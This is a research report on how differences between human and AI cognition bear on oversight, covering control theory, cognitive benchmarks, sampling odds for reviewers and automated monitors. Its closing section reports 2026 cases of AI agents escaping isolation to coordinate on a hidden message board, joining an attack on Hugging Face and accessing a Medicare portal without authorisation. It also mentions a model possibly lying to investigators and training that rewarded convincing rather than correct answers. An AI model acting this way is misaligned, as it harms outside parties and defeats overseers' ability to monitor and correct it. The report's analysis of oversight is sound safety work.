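# Which differences between human and deep-learning cognition matter most for long-run oversight of AI

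## What oversight asks of people, and what is being compared

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means observing an AI system, understanding and judging what it does, and being able to correct it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. AI systems differ from people in kind as well as in degree. They work faster, run as many copies, learn differently and fail in different situations. Over the coming decades, some of these differences may cause oversight to fail, while others may matter little.

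Suppose a railway company gives an AI system a month to rebuild the software that schedules repairs for each stretch of track. The system delivers 40,000 lines of new code, a statistical model of track wear, the results of several hundred tests and a twelve-page summary. Five engineers must approve or refuse the package. They know the railway better than the system does, including which culverts flood and which crews can work at night. The system is better at the statistics, and it produced more code than the five could carefully read in a month. Nothing in the package looks wrong. What would the engineers have to be able to do for their approval to mean anything?

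### The four steps of oversight

They would have to observe the relevant facts, including the code, the test logs and the approaches the system tried and dropped, not just the summary. From those facts, they would have to understand what the system did and why the results came out as they did. They might find, for example, that the wear model treats a missed inspection as a clean one. They would then have to judge whether that is acceptable, given what the railway is for, and intervene if it isn't, by refusing the package, repairing the model or cutting off the system's access to the live timetable.

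This division adapts a loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Their example is a hospital tool that flags bleeding on head scans. A radiologist watches for missed bleeds and false alarms, concludes that a wrong flag endangers a patient, decides to override it and changes the report. A clinical safety officer follows the same steps more slowly, looking at patterns across many patients, and the hospital may eventually suspend the tool for some conditions. Oversight can therefore run at several speeds and through several people, so someone else could still catch a problem that the radiologist misses.

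Gaube and colleagues group observation and most of understanding under monitoring. Separating the two is useful because a difference between people and machines can impair one without affecting the other. A complete log of the system's actions makes observation nearly perfect, but it doesn't help engineers understand the system if they can't interpret the log. To intervene, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers need authority, skill and willingness, as well as an available action whose consequences they can accept. Engineers with full authority to refuse the package may still approve it because the old software is failing and the director wants the new one on Monday.

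Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. Control is operational and acts before or while a system runs to prevent failures, for example by setting a hard limit on what the software may access. Oversight works after the event or at the level of policy to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by some control. An auditor who finds a fault before release, for instance, prevents no harm unless someone fixes it. This is a good reason to include intervention in the broad sense of oversight used here.

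The distinction matters in practice when AI systems write software. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of such code changes is not meaningful, since even a program's own developers very often do not understand what a change will do, although tests or formal proofs can still check the result. They offer no measurements, and the claim is too general, because a competent programmer can follow a small change to a familiar program. It is hard to dispute for a month of changes, and the engineers would do better to test the finished package before it goes live than to watch the system write it. Manheim and Homewood also warn about the "human in the loop" whose whole job is to approve what a machine has in effect already decided, which makes an automatic process look as if someone is overseeing it. The engineers avoid that role only if they can detect failures, and on Manheim and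 Homewood's account no form of oversight works without that ability.

### What it takes to be in control

The purpose of oversight is to keep people in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues, with some justification, that much of the writing on losing control never establishes what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it comes regardless of what anyone does. The paper gives four conditions for being in control: an ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and sufficient agreement between the overall goals and the goals of the parts.

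A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Oversight is such a loop, with understanding as a separate step. Chin and colleagues cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that whoever regulates a system well must have a good model of it. The model needs to contain only the features that matter for control, so the engineers do not need to know everything that happened inside the AI system during the month, but they do need to know how its wear model behaves when inspections are missing.

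Requisite variety also comes from Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, who set it out in 1956. A regulator must have enough different responses to deal with the disturbances that can occur. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does one that measures the temperature once a year. In the simplest version, suppose that *D* different disturbances can occur, that the regulator has *R* different responses, and that no response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible, whatever the regulator does. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four outcomes remain possible. To always produce one acceptable outcome, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

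The engineers can approve or refuse a package that might contain any of several hundred faults. Refusing it has the same outcome whichever fault is present: the old software keeps running. This breaks the assumption about outcomes on which the counting rests. Blunt responses such as refusal, shutdown and restoring an earlier version therefore let an overseer handle a great variety of faults without matching the system fault for fault. They work only while the earlier state is still there to go back to, and only if somebody has seen a reason to use them. The overseer must also be willing to use them. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety that a regulator possesses from the variety that it will actually exercise, as with a heater that its owner has set never to run at full power. A right of refusal that no one has used in three years may likewise be a response that the overseer possesses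 but will not exercise.

The condition about goals is the most encouraging of the four for anyone who must oversee a more capable party. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company sets routes, schedules and bonuses, the drivers do the driving, and the company can be in control of its deliveries even if none of its directors can drive a truck. An overseer can therefore be worse than a subordinate at the subordinate's work and still be in control. This is less reassuring for AI, because the company knows roughly what drivers want, since they are people, and finds out within a day whether the parcels arrived. The railway's engineers have much less evidence about what the AI system is disposed to do, and a bad model of track wear might take ten years to show. Chin and colleagues also point out that giving subordinates more freedom lets them cope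 with more surprises but leaves more room for their goals to diverge from the company's.

### Loss of control, sudden and gradual

In this report, loss of control means that people can no longer set the goals of AI systems or correct what the systems do. Chin and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that a person or a court can lose some control whenever AI gets in the way of reaching a goal. Our definition is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad consensus review of the research, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

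"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, surveyed existing definitions and found disagreement over whether the loss must be irreversible and whether the AI must exceed human intelligence. They propose grading events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain; a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; a "strict" one is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. Persistence matters more than severity for oversight, because human intervention still works if people can correct an error, even a ruinous one.

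*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts an existing distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Active loss can also happen over years, although people tend to picture it as sudden and passive loss as gradual. At the railway, an active loss might be software that disables the means of restoring the old version. A passive loss could follow a long run of successful approvals, if nobody at the company can any longer draw up a repair schedule or say what would be wrong with one.

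In the passive case, people lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that lose control of their own work because they are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. This gradual route has received less attention. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope, Uuk and colleagues leave passive routes out of their assessment of the evidence, and the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind. The lack of findings about gradual loss therefore partly reflects a lack of study.

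### How a deep-learning system is trained and run

Most leading AI systems use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A neural network is a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. In training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output falls short of the objective and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. No one writes down the rules that the network ends up following. They are spread across billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, which is one reason the understanding step is difficult.

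Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on selected examples and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, for tasks such as arithmetic or coding, from an automatic check. Either way, it captures only part of what the developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

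After training, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer issues an update. A running copy of the model is called an instance, and many instances can run at once from the same weights. Besides its weights, an instance has only its context, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

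A model by itself only turns input into output. To get the railway's month of work from it, developers surround the model with software, often called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes and call itself again. The model and its scaffolding together make an AI system, and a system that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an AI agent. The scaffolding matters to any comparison with people because a model that can use a computer presents an overseer with very different problems from a model with the same weights that can't run code.

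### Capability and propensity

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an active loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three, and therefore about how likely such a loss of control is. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do.

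Some measurements support the distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in performance, and including the propensities improved predictions of performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* offers a wider set of tests. The tester uses instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, scores its responses against an interval attached to each test item, and uses the results to estimate where the model stands. An interval suits a propensity better than a pass mark does, because both too much and too little caution can spoil a task. The preference for red or blue serves to test the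 method, and none of this work shows that anyone can yet measure a tendency to deceive overseers.

Comparisons of human and machine cognition, including the cognitive profiles that set a system beside a human sample on several mental abilities, mainly compare capability. They provide evidence about what a system could do to its overseers, but little evidence about what it would do. The railway's system might be able to hide a flaw from five engineers and yet have no tendency to hide anything. A safety argument from inability, which holds that a system cannot do the harm in question, needs only facts about capability. Once that argument fails, the case for safety has to rest on propensity and opportunity.

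### The oversight gap and three questions

The engineers who oversee the railway's software have testing tools, colleagues, outside auditors and very likely other AI systems, so the comparison should count their abilities with this help. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system and its assisted overseer on a given task. Within the same package, the system can be better at the statistics and the engineers better at the culverts.

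Oversight can be adequate despite a capability gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate measure, the oversight gap, as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. If the package needs 400 hours of expert review and receives 60, the gap is 340 hours. Hours are a crude unit, though, because 400 hours from people who cannot follow the statistics might close very little of the gap. The paper also distinguishes oversight achieved from the capacity to achieve it, since a company may have the reviewers but decline to pay for their time.

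The two gaps can move in opposite directions. A more capable system may make fewer errors, so its work needs less checking, and it may supply better tools for the checking that remains. But it may also produce more work, with higher stakes and in a form that fewer people can follow. We can't tell from the system's growing lead alone which effects will be larger.

So each difference between human and deep-learning cognition has to face the same three questions:

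1. Does the difference break one of the four steps: observing, understanding, judging or intervening?
2. Can tools, organisation or other AI systems make up for it?
3. Will it last, or grow, over decades?

These questions were devised for this report and are not an established test. A difference can be a serious concern on one question but not on another. If a difference makes a step of oversight fail today, it matters less in the long run if a simple tool can fix the problem, or if it comes from a method of building AI systems that developers may soon abandon. A mild handicap that worsens every year and that no tool relieves deserves more worry than it usually gets.

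Some differences help the overseer. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave extensive logs, chains of thought and records of their internal activity, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Continuous monitoring is also feasible for AI agents, while for human staff it is neither practical nor socially acceptable. If the railway had given the job to a human contractor, the five engineers could hardly have asked for a recording of every keystroke in the month. Chan and colleagues offer these advantages as possibilities and have not measured how much oversight they yield.

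## How human and AI abilities are measured against each other

Researchers compare AI systems with people by giving both the same tasks. The results depend on the tasks, the people recruited and the help each side may use. Most researchers want to know how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the whole range of human mental abilities. The results are also relevant to the separate question of whether people can oversee a system.

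### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for comparing human and AI abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions (such as planning and holding back a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The framework covers what a system can do regardless of how, so a system may pass a memory test by any mechanism.

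Under the protocol, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that cannot have been in its training data, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should mirror the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

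Burnell and colleagues leave speed and propensities out of the taxonomy. Speed depends partly on chips and network connections, so they want testers to measure it alongside every faculty. They say propensities are critical to deployment decisions but beyond the scope of the paper. Both choices make sense in an account of cognition, but they limit what an overseer can learn from a profile. Two systems could have the same profile even if one takes a month to deliver the railway's package and the other takes an afternoon, or if one reports its failed tests and the other hides them.

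The paper illustrates profiles only with hypothetical systems, and many of the tests needed to profile a real one are missing. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Some of these measurements would be particularly useful to an overseer, since the taxonomy's metacognition category includes noticing one's own errors and judging how likely an answer is to be right, and its social cognition category includes persuasion and deception. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, added executive functions to the gaps and announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill them. The contest produced some tests, and in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions. Under DeepMind's protocol, however, such a test still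 needs a human sample and an independent audit.

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical test, for six models from around 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. On verbal comprehension and working memory, the models mostly ranked at or above the 98th percentile of people. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six ranked below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked at the 10th.

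Those models are now outdated. For newer ones, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote tests that go far beyond human limits, including sequences of up to 1,600 items to hold in working memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but progress was uneven. The models soon came close to mastering algebra word problems, but improved more slowly when the same mathematics came in pictures. They made little progress in spotting what was missing from an image. The researchers scaled these tests against other models instead of people, so the results show which abilities are growing fastest but not where a 2026 system stands among humans.

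### A single score and an index of unevenness

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for AI systems, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains it covers. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored 0% for storing long-term memories.

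This score includes speed, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earn only three of the ten points available for it. They get full marks for reading, writing and simple sums, and none for tasks such as picking the angriest of several voices or moving a mouse pointer. The score stops at human level, so a system that writes a thousand times faster than a person gets the same marks for writing as one that writes slightly faster, even though the extra speed may be what overwhelms an overseer.

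Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they advise reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the psychological theory originated independently of AI, adapting human tests to machines and weighting the results are discretionary choices that need disclosure. The definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. This matters for oversight because a system that plans only on request is easier to supervise than one that also plans unasked.

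The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still takes its AI scores from their table.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure unevenness itself. For each task they take the system's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, gives the system's distance above or below the average person. They suggest capping it, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped values over all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their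 mean:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

The index, *J*, is 0 for a system that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowered the index to 0.91 because visual reasoning improved much more than mathematics.

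A falling index does not necessarily mean less risk. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which would make an autonomous loss of control less likely, while a more even system may be able to carry out complex plans by itself. They also warn that an uneven system with superhuman coding ability but little grasp of context could pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They leave the relationship between the index and real risks to future research. The index alone could not show how risky a system is, because it does not record which abilities are strong and which are weak.

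### Two systems with the same average

Suppose the railway can choose between two systems. The level system scores at the 70th percentile of DeepMind's human sample on all ten faculties. The uneven system scores at the 77th percentile on nine faculties and at the 7th on the other. Both average 70, since (9 × 77 + 7)/10 = 70. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the jaggedness index is 0 for the level system and about 0.66 for the uneven one. The uneven system's index is the same whichever faculty is weak.

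If that faculty is perception, the uneven system may misread photographs of cracked rails. The engineers can discover this by testing it on a few dozen photographs whose contents they know, and then give the job to a person or another tool. They can still observe, understand, judge and intervene much as before.

A weakness in metacognition is much worse, because the system is then poor at judging which parts of its own work are unreliable. Its twelve-page summary presents a guess about missed inspections as confidently as routine arithmetic, so the engineers lose their easiest way of deciding what to check. Because the system outperforms most people at everything else, the unsound parts of the package are likely to look as polished as the rest.

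Weak social cognition might help the engineers. A system that is bad at working out what other people believe would find it hard to mislead or persuade them. But it would also be bad at guessing what the engineers meant by an ambiguous instruction, so they would have more innocent misunderstandings to deal with. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the system's propensity to deceive, which the profile leaves out. If the system has no such propensity, the weakness causes misunderstandings without protecting the railway.

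A system that is weak at learning would need people to keep telling it about the flooding culverts. The company would find this tiresome, but the repetition would keep the engineers' knowledge in use and the system dependent on them. Someone who wants a capable assistant may therefore rank the same two profiles differently from someone who wants to stay in control.

### Why the assisted overseer is the right comparison

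Even a complete profile would compare the system with a representative sample of adults, when the relevant comparison is with the five engineers who check the railway's software package. The capability gap that matters is between the system and those engineers, with all their help, on that task. A system at the 95th percentile of adults for reasoning may still be behind a trained engineer with a program that checks proofs. Social cognition at the 40th percentile may still be enough for a system to mislead a reviewer who has already read 300 pages that day.

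The same system can score differently depending on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics with an expert average and its visual reasoning with a general-population average. Against ordinary adults, its mathematics score might well reach the cap of 3, which would raise the index from 1.50 to 2.01.

They acknowledge that they compare a bare model with unaided people, although in practice both use tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the human sample the same tools. That is fair for comparing minds, but overseers and AI systems do not have the same tools. The engineers can walk out and look at the track, and the system can run ten thousand simulations overnight. A comparison meant for oversight should give each side the tools and access it will have in practice.

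An examiner could test the engineers more directly, without measuring each faculty, by planting known faults in packages like the railway's and counting how many they find with their usual help and in their usual time. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about deployment, insisting that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work. Profiles would still help to explain why the engineers missed a fault and to predict what they might miss when a new model arrives.

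The median adult is the right comparison when ordinary people oversee an AI system, such as patients who must judge what it tells them about their treatment. Even then, the relevant measure is how well these people judge with whatever help they have.

### How long a measured gap lasts

A gap between human and AI ability that an overseer relies on today may close before the next review. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. A leading model scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, reported that by the end of that year the winner of its contest had reached 24% and the best verified commercial model 37.6%. The top verified score in July 2026 was 92.5%.

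Something similar happened in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 consists of exceptionally difficult problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier was completed in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, although not the same six. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98%. Both gaps were almost total at first and had nearly closed fourteen months later.

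However, the two mathematics figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Digital Applied (2026) notes that scores then rose across the board while the rankings broadly held, which suggests that models had been marked wrong for correct answers to faulty problems. This explains only part of the rise, because even if the best model of July 2025 had been right on all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved only about a third of the 43 that remain.

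An overseer should therefore hesitate to rely on an AI's weakness in a testable mental task. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed the abstract reasoning in the ARC-AGI puzzles among the barriers that made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. AI may have improved unusually fast on these two tests, since developers have good reason to work on the weaknesses that famous tests expose. The image problems that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used attracted less attention, and the models improved on them much more slowly.

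A nearly perfect score shows only that a system can answer those questions in a particular set-up, and the answers may not be its own work if the questions were in its training data. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of its 48 Tier 4 problems. Leaked answers cannot explain all of GPT-5 Pro's results, because five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. But success may fail to carry over to similar tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. It also came last on Humanity's Last Exam, another set of difficult questions, in the tables OpenAI published to show the model's strengths.

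The railway's work is also harder to check than the test problems. A marker can establish whether a FrontierMath answer is right, but a wrong wear model might look right for ten years. The engineers can't tell from a score of 97.6% on problems with checkable answers how often a system goes wrong on problems without them.

Low scores can mislead too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, to settings that let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings open to every user are fair, but software built for the test is not. That rule is sensible for a competition, but an overseer who wants to know what a system might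 do has to consider the custom-built software as well.

How much a high score proves thus depends on what the overseer wants to conclude from it. Anyone who had argued that AI systems were safe because they could not do advanced mathematics would have to give up that argument after September 2026, but there is much less evidence for trusting a system with unchecked mathematical work. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* criticizes people who raise the standard whenever AI meets it. That complaint may be fair in a debate about intelligence, but overseers have a good reason to replace a test that every new model passes, since it no longer helps them find where the models fail.

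### The view that the differences are overstated

Some psychologists think people exaggerate the contrast between human and machine minds. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles and concluded that the two work in comparable ways. They argue that both rely more on statistics, association and approximation than on strict logic, and that both are prone to biases, distorted memories and decisions that are hard to explain. In their view, critics who dismiss language models as pattern matchers are comparing them with an idealised human who reasons through deep symbolic understanding. They accept that humans and machines still differ in embodiment, intention and conscious experience.

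They are right about the idealised human. When an engineer knows that a culvert will flood, she often cannot fully explain how she knows, yet the railway still manages to oversee her. It would be unreasonable to insist that an AI system's reasoning must be completely transparent before anyone can oversee it. Newer models may also fit the thesis better than older ones, if the drop in Gemini's jaggedness index holds up over more than two tasks.

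But the argument is largely about mechanisms, and two minds that work on similar principles can still have very different strengths and weaknesses. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can infer a good deal about a candidate from a short interview. That inference would have failed for the 2024 models that beat 98% of people at verbal comprehension but almost nobody at perceptual reasoning. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system excel in one area may overestimate it in its weakest ones. An engineer can make that mistake even about a system whose mechanisms closely resemble her own.

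Similarity between human and AI cognition would not be entirely reassuring either. If people and AI systems share biases, a human reviewer will tend to overlook the mistakes the system is inclined to make, and the more alike they are, the less human review adds. How much their errors overlap is an empirical question that a review of parallels between them cannot settle.

Some differences that matter to an overseer have little to do with how a mind works. Even if an engineer's brain and a neural network followed exactly the same principles, a railway could make ten thousand copies of the network overnight, but not of the engineer.

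## Speed, copying and the volume of work

The railway's engineers would struggle to check a month of the AI system's work even if none of its 40,000 lines of code were more sophisticated than their own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could be far superior to a human one. A mind with speed superiority can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind with collective superiority consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing person or group. A mind with quality superiority is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so people could not match it just by adding time or staff.

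Neither speed nor copying requires deeper thought than a person's. A mind a hundred times faster than an engineer's could do her year's work in two and a half days, and she could follow every step given a year. A thousand systems with the ability of a junior programmer can write far more than a senior programmer can check. Bostrom had extreme versions in mind, but much milder ones cause problems for overseers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts.

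### Copies that share what they learn

Copying a neural network is cheap because its weights work the same way on any suitable chip. Anyone with the weights file can make an exact copy, so each additional copy costs only the hardware and electricity needed to run it.

Geoffrey Hinton argues that identical copies of a neural network can share far more information with each other than people can. People mostly share knowledge through sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each. Copies of a network can each study different material, work out how they would change their weights, and average the changes. With a trillion weights, they can exchange about a trillion numbers in one round, so every copy learns from what the others studied. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be useless in another.

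The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a trillion numbers don't hold a trillion separate facts. It also applies only to training. Once a model is in use and its weights are fixed, its instances must share discoveries through messages and files, as people do, although they read and write much faster.

Copying helps overseers too. What they learn by testing one instance largely applies to all the others, and one repair to the weights can reach every copy, though copies also share their errors. Overseers can also restart an instance from the same recorded context, change one detail and see what it does differently, which they can't do with a human employee.

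Unlike human minds, AI systems can be copied, and this difference is likely to last. It could easily outlast deep learning, because people can copy any program that runs on digital chips. That would change if developers moved to the "mortal" computers Hinton considered in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). These might save a great deal of energy, but their weights depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware and are lost when it fails.

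### What a hundred reviewers can catch

A hypothetical company has 30,000 AI agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, such as editing a file or starting a test, for a total of 30 million actions a day. Its 100 reviewers each read 1,000 actions a day, which gives them about 29 seconds per action in an eight-hour shift. Together they read 100,000 actions, or 0.33% of the total. In this example, the reviewers pick actions at random, never tire and recognise every fault they read.

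How well this works depends on how common the fault is. If a fraction *f* of all actions are faulty, a randomly chosen action is sound with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* actions the reviewers read are sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that they read at least one faulty action is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose one action in 10,000 is faulty. The reviewers can expect to read *n* × *f* = 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 faulty actions a day, and the chance that they read none is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose a single action out of the 30 million is disastrous. The chance that anyone reads it is 0.33%, because the reviewers read one action in 300 and the disastrous one is no more likely than any other to be among them.

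| Faulty actions per day | Expected number read | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 300 | 1 | 63% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.33% |

Random reading is therefore good at finding frequent misbehavior but almost useless for catching a single disastrous act. Even if the agents repeated the act once a day, the reviewers would have only about a 70% chance of finding it within a year. The company would need 15,000 reviewers to have an even chance of reading one particular action on the day it happens.

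A sensible company would use an automated monitor to choose which actions its reviewers read, rather than choosing at random. Suppose the monitor checks every action, flags one in 300, and has a 90% chance of flagging the disastrous one. The same 100 reviewers can read everything it flags, so their chance of reading the disastrous action rises from 0.33% to 90%. But they now depend on the monitor, because they never see what it fails to flag.

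### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works in roughly this way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. If both figures cover the same agents, each averaged a little over 1,000 decisions a day, so the invented workload is realistic.

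A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person, though that is few enough to read properly.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they count only what the monitors caught. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. A company could find out how much its monitor misses by using what Chan and colleagues call "oversight red-teaming", in which testers direct an AI system to subvert the research and see whether the company's normal oversight catches it.

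In a more alarming case in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation discovered an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 700 of them eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the outside inquiry that followed. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Each would have had to read almost 3,900 items a day for the three of them to cover all 70,000 in that time.

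The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the hacking, to analyze the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they found agents unreliable for this kind of investigation, but judged that reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time. They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it if it had. So although the records were available, the investigators' understanding of what had happened depended partly on a model involved in it.

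In the third case, OpenAI took until August 2026 to learn that its agents had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Such a delay may do no harm if the fault is in an unused draft, but shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done on someone else's system.

### When AI does the research on AI

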